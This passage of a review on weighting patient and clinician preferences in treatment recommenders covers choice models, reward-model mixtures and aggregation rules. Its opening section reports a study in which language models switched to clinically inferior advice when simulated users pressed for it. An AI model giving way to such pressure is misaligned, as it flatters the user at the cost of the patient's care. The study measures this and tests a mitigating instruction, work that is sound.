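Attempts to make GPT-5.2 more responsive had little effect. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. On the cardiology case alone, asking it to score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of expected shifts from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance. The study is best read as a pilot because it had two cases, one run per condition and ratings that no clinician checked.

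### Does it matter who is speaking?

A model that gives weight to whatever preferences it is given may count the person typing more than the person who will take the drug. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on cases involving older adults, children and animals. In each conversation, a simulated user asked for advice and could press for an option that clinical guidance rates as inferior.

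For each of 112 cases about older adults, the researchers wrote two versions with the same clinical facts, one in which the user was the patient and one in which the user was the patient's adult child. They counted how often a model that had given appropriate advice to a neutral question gave inappropriate advice within five turns.

| Who is speaking | No stated preference | Preference for the inferior option | Increase |
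|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 14.5% | 45.3% | 30.8 points |
| Adult child | 15.2% | 44.7% | 29.5 points |

Averaged over seven models, the two increases differ by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.1 points in one direction to 4.7 in the other. The models may therefore treat patients and caregivers somewhat differently on average, but probably not very differently. Individual models varied more. GPT-5.6 Sol gave way more often to caregivers and Kimi K2.5 more often to patients, although both differences are close to the limit of what chance could produce.

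Equal treatment may not be a fault here, because the requested option was always clinically inferior and the model would ideally have resisted both speakers. Mishra and colleagues do not assume that the right advice depends on who asks. But a competent patient who refuses a recommended drug has a claim that her son lacks when he refuses it for her. A model that cannot distinguish these situations has no basis for weighting them differently.

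The models' responses also seldom included a question about the patient's preferences or advice to check them. Of the responses examined, 2.4 per cent did so when an adult child asked a neutral question, and 14.1 per cent when the child pressed for the inferior option. For a treatment recommender, a question about what the patient wants would often be more useful than a better estimate of w.

Mishra and colleagues instructed models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. In cases about children where a caregiver with an assigned manner of speaking pressed for the inferior option, the instruction reduced the rate of switching to inappropriate advice from 40.1 to 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

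The exact rates may be inaccurate, because another language model judged the advice. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. On those they could compare directly, their ratings showed that pressure for the inferior option raised switching by 20 and 17 points, while the language model's ratings showed an increase of 47. The model may therefore overstate the size of the effect. The cases were also constructed, and the simulated users kept repeating their request, which real families may not do.

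### Weighting clinicians by what they know

PiPrO gives all physicians the same weight. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a system that weights individual clinicians differently. It would learn from overrides, when a clinician rejects or changes a program's recommendation. Overrides are common. A review they cite found that clinicians overrode 46 to 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study.

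Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types according to their cause:

| Type | Cause | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that is not in the record | Its description of the patient |
| Judgement | The clinician has the same information but disagrees | Its estimate of which treatment is better |
| Workflow | There is no time or staff to follow the advice | Nothing |
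| Protocol | A local rule requires something else | Its description of the clinic |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

In PiPrO's simulation, any disagreement with the outcome is an error. Here, only the second type of override is mainly evidence about which treatment is better. Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so a program would have to infer the type from their past behaviour, what they did instead, and any reason they gave.

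The weighting builds on the Bradley–Terry model. If a clinician replaces recommendation r with treatment a, the formula is

P(a preferred to r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [value of a − value of r]))

with β = β₀ + β₁ × κ. Here κ is the clinician's estimated capability, from 0 to 1, in the relevant area of medicine. The more capable the clinician, the more the system learns from the choice. Because κ depends on the area, a clinician could count for a lot in decisions about diabetes and for less in decisions about heart failure. So this is a weight that varies from case to case, although only among clinicians.

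Suppose a program recommends starting a heart failure drug, and 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they have never started that drug themselves. The other 15, who are experienced, accept the recommendation. A model that weights all 50 equally would learn to favor referral and stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

Weighting by capability can correct this only if the weights differ enough. The training procedure uses β both inside the formula and as a multiplier on each record, so its effect on the ranking is squared. For the 15 experienced clinicians to prevail, their β must be more than about 1.53 times that of the other 35, since 15 × 1.53² is about 35. The data don't determine that ratio. The designers choose β₀ and β₁, much as a clinic would have to choose w.

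The system could also rate an expert who is right but unusual as incapable, because it judges clinicians capable when its current model predicts their choices well. It then gives those clinicians more weight in updating the model. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the model against patients' later outcomes, which requires carefully separating a treatment's effects from differences between the patients who received it. They also warn that if capable clinicians share a bias, the weighting will amplify it, and that once the program stops recommending a treatment, it stops collecting the overrides that could show that this was a mistake.

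The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, and grew out of its work with clinicians. The paper reports no results, and validation is under way.

Patients have no weight of their own in this system. "Patient preference" appears as a reason a clinician might select for an override, but it is not one of the five types. If a clinician drops an injection because the patient cannot bear needles, the system would presumably classify the override as context, a fact missing from the record. That might well improve the recommendation for the next such patient, but only if the clinician asked about needles and passed the answer on.

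## How can a model keep patient and provider preferences apart?

A clinic needs separate patient and provider scores before it can set a mixing weight. PiPrO is one way to get them. Other statistical methods range from a single model that allows for variation between people to a separate model for each person. The more a method separates people, the fewer answers there are for estimating each preference weight.

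### A spread of weights

Mixed logit separates people least. It is the kind of model behind the means and standard deviations in the cholesterol study. Each person has their own set of weights, β, drawn from a distribution (usually a normal one). For one person,

likelihood of their answers = average over all possible β of [P(answer 1 | β) × P(answer 2 | β) × …]

Each P is the ordinary choice probability for someone with weights β, and common values of β count more in the average. The analyst fits the model by finding the means and standard deviations of β that make everyone's answers jointly most likely. To multiply the probabilities inside the brackets, the analyst must know which answers came from the same person, but doesn't need to know whether that person is a patient or a provider.

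Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, used mixed logit to analyse a survey of 1,784 patients and 168 physicians in China about drugs for type 2 diabetes. The patients' weight for a pill over an injection had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The physicians' weight had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If the weights are normally distributed, about 30 per cent of patients and 19 per cent of physicians would prefer an injection, other things being equal.

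Those estimates come from a separate model for each group. A single mixed logit fitted to both groups shows how much people differ, but not who is at which end. It also fits one bell curve to everyone's preferences. If most patients strongly dislike needles and most physicians barely mind them, the curve peaks between the two groups, where there may be few people.

In *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, Hoedemakers, Karimi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 705 Dutch respondents from five groups: people with several chronic diseases, informal carers, professionals, payers and policymakers. In a mixed logit fitted to all respondents, enjoyment of life ranked first on average and cost last. But the standard deviations were large for every outcome, so the team fitted a second model to identify which respondents had similar preferences.

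### A few types of people

That second model was a latent class model, which replaces the continuous spread with a small number of types. Everyone of the same type has the same weights. For one person,

likelihood of their answers = share of type 1 × [P(answer 1 | type 1) × P(answer 2 | type 1) × …] + share of type 2 × [P(answer 1 | type 2) × P(answer 2 | type 2) × …] + …

The analyst chooses the number of types, then estimates each type's share of respondents and its preference weights together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each respondent belongs to each type. As with mixed logit, the analyst needs to know which answers came from the same respondent, but not whether that respondent is a patient or a provider. If that information is available, the analyst can use it afterwards to check whether the types correspond to patients and providers.

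A model may not keep patient and provider preferences apart. In *Alignment of preferences in the treatment of multiple myeloma*, Fifer, Ho and colleagues (2020) surveyed 124 patients, 43 carers, 28 physicians and 34 nurses in Australia about treating this bone marrow cancer. They fitted one model to all four groups and found two types of respondent. Extra terms let some weights differ between the groups within each type. One type, about 61 per cent of respondents, cares a great deal about survival. The other 39 per cent, which I call the "balanced" type, give survival much less weight relative to everything else.

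Take a daily tablet and a monthly infusion that adds two years of survival, with everything else equal. The published weights imply these chances of choosing the infusion:

| | Survival-focused type | Balanced type |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 82% | 52% |
| Carers | 82% | 57% |
| Physicians | 82% | 72% |
| Nurses | 64% | 72% |

A survival-focused patient's preferences are closer to those of a survival-focused physician than to those of a balanced patient. The two types of patient differ by 30 percentage points, whereas the average patient and the average physician differ by only about 8 (70 and 78 per cent), because the model assumes that every group has the same mix of types. A recommender that recorded only people's roles would miss most of the disagreement about this choice.

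The exact match between patients and physicians in the first column is partly an assumption, because Fifer and colleagues let a group's weight differ only where they found a significant difference. If 61 per cent of the 28 physicians are survival-focused, that is about 17 people, too few to detect any but a large difference. The difference between the two types of patient does not depend on this assumption.

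The model can also estimate which type a new patient is. Before she answers anything, the chance that she is the balanced type is 39 per cent. It rises to 63 per cent if she chooses the tablet in the example, and to 82 per cent if she then makes a second choice like it.

Roles sometimes help predict types. In *Stakeholder preferences for attributes of digital health technologies*, respondents' stakeholder group helped predict which of three classes they belonged to, but so did their age, gender and country. *Preferences of healthcare providers regarding future follow-up care*, a survey about cancer, found a class with a high proportion of general practitioners (35 out of 40) that strongly disliked taking on extensive follow-up tasks. The label "provider" can therefore also be too broad.

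Fitting classes separately to patients and providers makes the two groups harder to compare. Xiang and colleagues found six classes of patients and six of physicians. One class in each group, containing 14 per cent of patients and 23 per cent of physicians, cared most about lowering blood sugar. The largest class of patients, at 31 per cent, mainly wanted to avoid cost and had no direct counterpart among the physicians. The two blood-sugar classes come from different models whose weights are not on a common scale, so their resemblance is a matter of judgement. The same is true of the three classes per group in the cholesterol study.

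A class can also be a collection of inconsistent answers. Hoedemakers and colleagues found classes that favoured enjoyment of life (39 per cent), the experience of care (20 per cent) and physical health (18 per cent). The remaining 24 per cent had small weights on nearly everything. Small average weights can result from disagreement as well as indifference, so a recommender that assumed these respondents had mild preferences could be wrong about many of them.

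### Matching a new patient to a type

Some researchers want to use patient types in the clinic. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (Wickramasekera, Shackley and Rowen, 2025) reviews 22 tools that ask patients to make choices and report back what seems to matter to them. One proposal it describes starts with types found in an earlier survey and picks the questions that best tell them apart. Everyone gets the same first question, the answer determines the second, and the program then assigns the patient to the most likely type. Two questions fit easily into an appointment, but the program gives the patient her type's weights even on matters it never asked her about.

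Shaoibi, Neelon and Lenert (2020), in *Shared Decision Making*, also use earlier patients' outcomes. Their method, Bayesian collaborative filtering, sorts patients into types by their survey choices, then recommends the treatment that left earlier patients of the same type most satisfied. This could correct for patients misjudging in advance how much they will mind an injection.

The team tested the method on simulated patients and varied how much the types overlapped and how strongly treatment affected satisfaction. They compared it with a two-stage method and measured accuracy by kappa, which is 0 when the recommended treatment matches the best one only as often as chance would and 1 when it always matches. With two equally common treatments, a kappa of 0.70 would mean that 85 per cent of recommendations were right.

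| Simulated types | Effect of treatment on satisfaction | Kappa, collaborative filtering | Kappa, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Moderate | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Well separated | Moderate | 0.73 | Did not converge |
| Well separated | Large | 0.83 | Did not converge |

The new method beats the old one only when the types are well separated. Its accuracy barely depends on separation and improves more with a larger treatment effect. The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95 per cent interval for the estimate of 0.70 runs from 0.052 to 0.88, unless the lower figure is a misprint for 0.52.

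A bigger weakness is that the method assumes distinct types exist and that different types do better on different treatments. The simulation was built on the same assumptions. If real preferences vary smoothly, any boundary between types is arbitrary, and two patients on either side of it could get different recommendations despite wanting almost the same thing. Wickramasekera and colleagues conclude that neither this method nor the two-question approach has yet been shown to be valid.

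*Optimizing Conjoint Analysis Identification of Subgroup Preferences* (2016), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, described a model that estimates preferences and types in one step, without fixing the number of types in advance. In initial simulations, the model classified people about 20 per cent better than a two-stage method.

### Mixtures of reward models

Chatbot developers have a version of the latent class model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward model with several and train them as follows:

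1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts all of that user's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the users assigned to it.
3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

Each user belongs entirely to one type at every step, unlike in the usual latent class model. The developer must know which choices came from the same user and decide how many reward models to train.

In the main test, the language model GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. By the fourth round, the procedure had sorted every user into the correct group. This was an easy test, because everyone in a simulated group followed the same instructions, whereas real patients disagree among themselves.

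The researchers also trained single reward models on different mixes of the two groups. With equal numbers, the model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8 per cent accuracy and the second's with 70.4 per cent. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8 per cent, and at ten to one it fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. The paper also proves a minimum distance between a pooled model and the model that would suit a particular group. With two groups, that minimum is proportional to the other group's share of the answers, so it is nine times as large for a group that supplies 10 per cent of the answers as for one that supplies 90 per cent.

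Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a chatbot to improve the result for whichever group was currently worst off, an application of the maximin principle. GPT-4 judged how often each chatbot's answers beat those of the original model. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was larger in the ten-to-one mix:

| Pair of simulated groups | MaxMin | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, ten to one |
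|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The smaller group's large gains come from the comparison with the last column. But the paper describes the users behind the MaxMin reward models as evenly split, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, one group gains 2 to 8 points and the other gains 1 to 2. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

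*MPO* (2025) argues that this kind of training is unstable and takes a lot of compute, since it requires several reward models and further reinforcement learning. It proposes mixing preferences after training, in a step that takes less compute. It also shows that MaxMin amounts to training on a weighted sum of rewards, using whichever weights make the sum smallest, so with two groups all the weight goes to the one that is worse off.

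MaxMin training uses separate reward models to train a single chatbot that still treats everyone alike. A treatment recommender can instead keep the reward models separate and show both rankings to the patient and the clinician.

### When providers are few

If the dataset has group labels, the analyst can fit one model to patients and another to providers. Neither group's data then affects the estimates for the other. The drawback is that the provider estimates are noisier, because surveys usually reach far fewer providers than patients.

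The diabetes study shows the problem in its weights for reductions in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Patients gave a reduction of 1.5 points a weight of 1.08 and a reduction of 2.5 points a weight of 1.18. Physicians gave the same reductions weights of 0.42 and 0.35, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.13. A recommender that took the physicians' weights literally would rank the weaker drug above the stronger one. The difference between the physicians' two weights is well within the margin of error, though physicians could have a reason to prefer the smaller reduction, such as a worry about lowering blood sugar too far.

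A small sample also limits which models an analyst can fit. *What do patients and dermatologists prefer regarding low-risk basal cell carcinoma* used latent classes for patients but a simpler model for dermatologists, of whom there were fewer. It could therefore look for groups with different preferences only among the patients.

Fifer and colleagues considered separate models for the myeloma survey but decided that their samples were too small, so they shared most weights across groups. Sharing weights makes the remaining differences between groups harder to interpret. Balanced physicians and balanced patients would accept roughly the same extra annual cost for another year of survival, about $1,500 for physicians and $1,700 for patients. The physicians' survival weight is much larger, at 0.74 per extra year against 0.29, but their weight on cost is also about three times as large. Perhaps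 the physicians just answered more consistently. Because the model forces both groups to have the same weights on side effects and infusions, any difference in consistency can appear only in the weights that are free to vary.

A compromise is to let every weight differ between groups but pull the estimates together when the data are weak. Suppose the analyst expects the groups' true weights to differ by a typical amount d. The best estimate for physicians is then an average of the two groups' estimates, in which the physicians' own figure counts in proportion to 1/(its standard error)² and the patients' in proportion to 1/(its standard error² + d²). For the 2.5-point reduction in HbA1c, where the patients' standard error is 0.09, this gives:

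| Expected difference between groups (d) | Physicians' weight after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0 (no difference) | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| No limit (separate models) | 0.35 |

(This ignores the difference in scale between the two groups' weights.) With d at 0.1, the physicians' weight moves nearly halfway to the patients', even though no physician has changed their answer. With ten times as many physicians, it would move only to about 0.42. The small group's weight still moves towards the large group's, as in a pooled model, but it moves less as evidence about the small group accumulates. The analyst can estimate d from how far apart the groups are on all the attributes, but with only two groups and a dozen or so weights, the estimate will be rough.

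### A model for each person

The most separated design gives each person their own model. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, compared individual models with a group model on a harder question than which drug to take. Participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. One dataset had 30 participants and the other 80, and the researchers kept only people with at least 300 answers. They tried three standard machine learning methods:

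| Dataset and method | Accuracy, individual models | Accuracy, group model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people, XGBoost | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| 30 people, random forest | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| 30 people, neural network | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| 80 people, XGBoost | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| 80 people, random forest | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| 80 people, neural network | 88.8% | 87.0% |

Individual models were more accurate than group models in five of the six comparisons, by less than two percentage points each time. Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models consistently do better, and support this with a significance test on XGBoost. But in the larger dataset, XGBoost was the only method where the group model was more accurate, so a significant difference there counts against their conclusion.

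The narrow margins suggest that participants mostly agreed about who should get the kidney. They are weak evidence about patients and providers who disagree, and average accuracy can be high even when the group model predicts a few people badly. Also, few patients would answer 300 questions before choosing a cholesterol drug.

Individual models can manage with less data by borrowing from other people. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, do this for customers of an online wine shop. A customer's utility for a wine is the sum of four parts:

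utility = personal weights × the wine's attributes + the wine's general popularity + personal tastes × hidden characteristics of the wine + a random part

The model learns the hidden characteristics from everyone's purchases, so the purchases of customers with similar histories inform each other's predictions. A penalty on large values keeps the personal terms near zero unless the data support larger ones. A customer with few purchases therefore gets a ranking close to general popularity, and the ranking becomes more personal as purchases accumulate. The method recommended wines better than a popularity ranking, especially wines the customer had not bought before.

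A clinic that copied this would give new patients something close to the pooled ranking, and if most of its records came from one group, that group would largely determine what counts as popular. In prescription records, as in the shopping data Chen and colleagues study, not choosing an option doesn't always mean rejecting it. A customer may never have seen a particular wine, and a patient on tablets may never have heard of the injection. Chen and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons that are less likely to appear in the data. The correction needs a good estimate of which options people had the chance to choose, and in medicine those options depend on insurance and on the prescriber.

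A decision aid can also fit a model to one patient's answers on the spot. Wickramasekera and colleagues describe a British tool for persistent pain that does this, using a penalty to keep the estimates stable with so few answers. This approach keeps the most information about the individual, but a careless click can noticeably change the result. Of the 22 tools in the review, only two compared their best-matching treatment with the one the patient said they preferred.

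### Offering several near-equal options

A recommender can also avoid modelling preferences at all. Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, start from the observation that several treatments often lead to nearly the same outcome, such as survival. Instead of one best treatment, their program returns every treatment whose expected outcome is close enough to the best:

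include a treatment if its expected outcome ≥ (1 − ζ) × the best expected outcome

Here ζ (zeta) is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The patient and clinician then choose from the list, considering side effects, convenience or anything else the program does not account for. This method needs data on outcomes but not on preferences. Because it does not model preferences, it cannot average away disagreements between patient and clinician.

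Suppose the chosen outcome is the reduction in LDL and ζ is 0.1. If the best drug lowers LDL by 60 per cent, the list includes every drug that lowers it by at least 54 per cent. An injection and a tablet that each lower it by 60 per cent would both be on the list, and a patient who hates needles could take the tablet.

But if the only tablet lowers LDL by 35 per cent, it is not on the list, even though 60 per cent of patients would choose it over the fortnightly injection, according to the cholesterol study's average weights. To include it, the developer would have to raise ζ to about 0.42. The list would then also include injections that lower LDL by only 35 per cent, which are less convenient than the tablet and less effective than the stronger drug. Whoever sets ζ decides how much LDL reduction any patient may give up for convenience, and a patient willing to give up more has to rely on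 the clinician to mention the tablet.

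## Which rule should combine preferences that have been kept apart?

A patient choosing her own drug can look at both rankings and decide how much weight to give each. But a hospital choosing its formulary, the list of drugs it stocks, needs one answer for everybody. So do the people who write a clinical guideline or decide how a country allocates donor hearts. They all need an aggregation rule to combine the patients' scores with the providers'.

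Suppose a committee must adopt one of three treatment plans, and both groups have scored each plan out of 10:

| Plan | Patients | Providers | Equal average | Average with a provider weight of 0.7 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | **6.5** | 5.1 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 | **7.2** | 3 |

The three rules give three different plans from the same scores. The last column shows the maximin rule, which selects the plan whose lower group score is highest. Designers of group recommenders call this "least misery", and MaxMin-RLHF uses the same principle to train chatbots.

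Zheng (2017), in *Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation*, suggests that recommenders serving several parties could borrow either least misery or "most pleasure". Most pleasure picks the option with the highest score from any one party, so it would choose A here. Felfernig and Willemsen (2018), in *Handling Preferences*, found no in-depth analysis of which rule suits which context.

With a weighted average, the committee switches from plan A to plan C when the providers' weight passes about 0.54. Plan B never wins, because it scores 5 at every weight, while A and C both score about 6.2 at the switching point. A committee that wants B as a compromise can't get it by adjusting the weights.

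Zheng also describes a rule that improves one party's result as long as the other party's falls by no more than a set percentage, the tolerance. Suppose the committee takes the patients' favourite among the plans that keep the providers' score within the tolerance of their best score, 9. A tolerance of 40 per cent allows only C, 50 per cent also allows B, and 70 per cent adds A. Choosing the tolerance therefore decides the result, much as choosing a weight does.

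### What rankings alone can settle

If the committee has only rankings, it knows that patients rank the plans A, B, C and providers rank them C, B, A. The groups disagree about every pair, and if they count equally, all three plans have the same Borda count. Swapping the two groups and also swapping A with C would leave the data unchanged. A rule that favours no group and no plan in advance therefore has no basis for choosing between A and C, so it can only select B or produce a tie.

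The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. His theorem is about rules that turn several voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking, possibly with ties. It considers three requirements:

1. The rule works for any set of rankings, and its result is consistent: if X is at least as high as Y, and Y is at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
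2. If every voter puts X above Y, the result does too.
3. The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on where anyone puts Z.

With a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet all three are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's strict preferences always prevail.

The argument is short when the voters are two groups. Suppose patients put A above B, providers put B above A, and the rule sides with the patients. Now suppose the patients' full ranking is A, B, C and the providers' is B, C, A. The rule still puts A above B, by the third requirement. It also puts B above C, by the second requirement, because both groups do. Consistency then requires it to put A above C, although the providers prefer C to A. Siding with the patients on A and B therefore forces the rule to side with them on A and C, and repeating the step with the plans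 in other positions shows that it sides with them in every dispute.

Calling A and B a tie doesn't help. The same two rankings would still put A above C, so the patients would win that dispute. Applying the same argument again, this time from A and C to A and B, would then put A above B as the patients prefer, which contradicts the tie.

A committee that uses only rankings therefore has to give something up. The Borda count gives up the third requirement, which is why adding a weaker injection to the list could reverse the order of two other drugs in the earlier example. Another option is to restrict which rankings can occur. If the drugs can be ordered from most convenient to most effective, and everyone prefers drugs closer to their own ideal point in that order, majority voting among individuals gives a consistent ranking. But the outcome then depends on how many patients and providers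 vote, as it does in a pooled model.

Scores contain more information than rankings, but they avoid the problem only if they mean the same thing for both groups. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when voters report how strongly they prefer each option, as long as nobody can compare one voter's strength of preference with another's.

### Why weighted sums need a common scale

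Suppose providers had scored the plans out of 20 instead of 10, giving them 6, 10 and 18. Their preferences would be the same as before, including the relative sizes of the gaps between plans. But C would now have the highest equal average, with 10.5 against 8 for A, and the maximin choice would now be A, whose lower score is 6. The change of units alone would change the result under two of the three rules in the table.

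Multiplying the two groups' scores avoids this problem. John Nash proposed a rule of this kind for bargaining in 1950. The products are 30 for A, 25 for B and 27 for C, and doubling one group's scores doubles all three, so A still wins. However, the rule needs a zero point for each group, such as its score if negotiations fail. Setting zero at each group's lowest score, 3, makes the products for A and C zero, so B wins.

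Real survey data have the same problem. With the raw utilities from the cholesterol study, the recommendation changed from the injection to the tablet when the patients' weight passed about 0.64. But the patients' utilities cover about twice the range of the physicians'. If we divide each group's utilities by its total range, the recommendation changes when the weight passes about 0.78. A committee that gave patients a weight of 0.7 would therefore recommend the tablet using the raw utilities and the injection using the adjusted ones.

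The best-known argument for weighted sums comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His theorem of 1955 covers choices between gambles as well as certain outcomes. It assumes that each group, and also the committee, ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that if both groups are indifferent between two options, so is the committee. It follows that

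committee's utility = a × patients' utility + b × providers' utility + a constant

If the committee also prefers whatever both groups prefer, neither a nor b is negative.

The theorem doesn't determine the values of a and b, since any non-negative pair satisfies the assumptions unless both are zero. Doubling the providers' utilities makes no difference if the committee halves b, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone decides how a unit of utility for patients compares with a unit for providers.

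Harsanyi's assumptions do rule out maximin, as the three plans show. If the scores are utilities, a coin toss between A and C gives patients an expected utility of 6.5 and providers 6, so both groups prefer it to B, which gives each of them 5. A committee that insists on B overrules this shared preference. If it applies maximin to the expected utilities instead, the coin toss beats B, but it also beats both A and C, since one group scores only 3 under each. Someone who follows expected utility can never prefer a gamble to all of its possible outcomes.

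The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this last preference can be perfectly reasonable. A committee that cares about fairness may prefer tossing a coin to choosing A outright, because the coin gives each group a chance. Another objection is that the theorem's utilities describe choices between gambles, whereas those from a discrete choice experiment come from choices between drugs with stated attributes. Assuming that the two agree is an extra step, so Harsanyi's theorem offers only limited support for averaging survey utilities.

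Each rule needs a different kind of comparison between the groups:

| Rule | Plan chosen from the original scores | What the committee must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | A | The size of one group's gain with the size of the other's loss |
| Maximin | B | How well off each group is |
| Product of scores | A | Nothing between groups, but each needs a zero point |
| Both groups score it at least 5 | B | What counts as acceptable to each group |

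The last rule is close to what some health researchers use.

### How health bodies reach agreement

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on which unanswered questions research should address. Its *Guidebook* (2021) describes partnerships that bring these groups together "on an equal footing" and produce a list of ten priorities by consensus.

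The organisers first collect questions in a survey and remove those that research has already answered. Patients, carers and clinicians then vote on the rest. According to the James Lind Alliance's *JLA PSP process*, the 25 to 30 highest-ranked questions go to a workshop, where small groups rank them, the whole meeting reviews the result, and both steps are repeated. The Malnutrition Priority Setting Partnership's *A short guide for participants to the Malnutrition Priority Setting* (2019) tells participants to expect about 25 questions printed on cards. A facilitator lays the cards out on a table and helps the group put them in order.

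"Equal footing" describes how people take part, but doesn't by itself set a numerical weight for each group. In a workshop, a group's influence depends on who is in the room and how persuasive they are. In the earlier vote, it can depend on turnout. If 900 patients and 100 clinicians voted and the organisers added up the votes, patients could fill the whole shortlist. Ranking the questions within each group and then adding the two ranks would give the groups equal weight.

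A list of ten is also easier to agree on than a single choice, because it has room for both groups' favourites. The same is true of a formulary with the budget for more than one drug. If the committee in the example could adopt two plans, it could take A and C, and each group would get its first choice. Aggregation rules conflict much less when the options don't exclude each other.

Researchers who develop core outcome sets use explicit numerical rules. A core outcome set is the minimum list of outcomes, such as survival or pain, that every trial of treatments for a condition should measure. Many teams use the Delphi method, in which participants rate a long list of outcomes anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see a summary of the ratings and can change their own.

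Summarising everyone's preferences together hides disagreement between the groups. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that the final list will then depend on each group's share of the participants. The organisers could weight the groups instead, but the handbook notes that the weights are difficult to choose and that no guidance exists.

Suppose an outcome is kept if at least 70 per cent of all participants rate it 7 or more out of 9, and 80 per cent of patients and 50 per cent of professionals rate it that highly. In one real study, 97 patients and 98 professionals answered the first round. With that mix, the overall figure would be 65 per cent and the outcome would be dropped. In another, 215 patients and 88 professionals answered, so the figure would be 71 per cent and the outcome would be kept.

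Both studies avoided the problem by applying the cut-offs to each group separately. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, describe them along with a third, on what surgeons should tell patients before an operation for oesophageal cancer. In the first round, an item passed within a group if at least half the group rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 per cent rated it 1 to 3:

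| Topic | Items rated | Passed in both groups | Passed in one group | Passed in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 93 | 15 | 31 | 47 |
| Breast reconstruction | 34 | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 67 | 29 | 22 | 16 |

Even with separate results, the organisers have to decide which items to keep when the groups disagree. In colorectal surgery, keeping every item that either group passed leaves 46, while keeping only those that both passed leaves 15, because either group can then veto an item. These studies used the more inclusive rule after the first round. After the second round, they raised the main cut-off to 70 per cent, again for each group separately, and took the retained items to a face-to-face meeting.

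Separate cut-offs stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but they still treat a patient's 7 as equivalent to a surgeon's 7, which may be wrong. *The COMET Handbook* cites evidence that patients are more likely than professionals to rate an outcome as essential. If patients simply use higher numbers, more items will pass the patients' cut-off for that reason alone, and when an item needs both groups' approval, most vetoes will come from professionals.

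### Does it help to show each group the other's ratings?

Brookes and colleagues used these three studies to test whether feedback changes the result. In the second round, every participant saw their own earlier rating of each item. The researchers randomised participants to also see either a summary of their own group's ratings or separate summaries for patients and professionals. In two studies the summary was the average rating, and in the breast reconstruction study it was the percentage of people who rated the item 7 to 9.

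The type of feedback made no difference to how many ratings people changed or by how much, but it did affect which items were kept. Depending on the study, between 3 and 22 per cent of items were kept under one type of feedback and dropped under the other. Patients and professionals agreed on whether to keep 65 to 82 per cent of items when participants saw only their own group's ratings, and 74 to 94 per cent when they saw both groups' ratings.

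People apparently moved towards the other group's position after seeing only numbers, without reasons. This may be because learning that patients care a great deal about an outcome gives a professional relevant information, or it may be conformity. The trials can't separate the two, and as Brookes and colleagues point out, there is no correct core set to check the result against. More agreement makes a list easier to adopt but doesn't show that the list is better.

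The samples were made up of whoever took part in the three projects, and the researchers describe their statistical tests as largely exploratory. The oesophageal study's results are also harder to compare because participants received different second-round questionnaires. Those who saw only their own group's ratings rated only the items their group had passed.

The Delphi method at least asks for people's own ratings first, and Felfernig and Willemsen recommend the same for group recommenders. If people see each other's preferences too early, they tend to anchor on them, and the group may settle on an existing favourite before anyone has mentioned a relevant fact. Someone building a recommender from patient and provider preferences could collect the first answers privately, save them, and then record what changes when each group sees the other's. Comparing the saved answers with the final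 ones would show how much of the agreement came from the feedback.

### Averaging people's values for heart transplants

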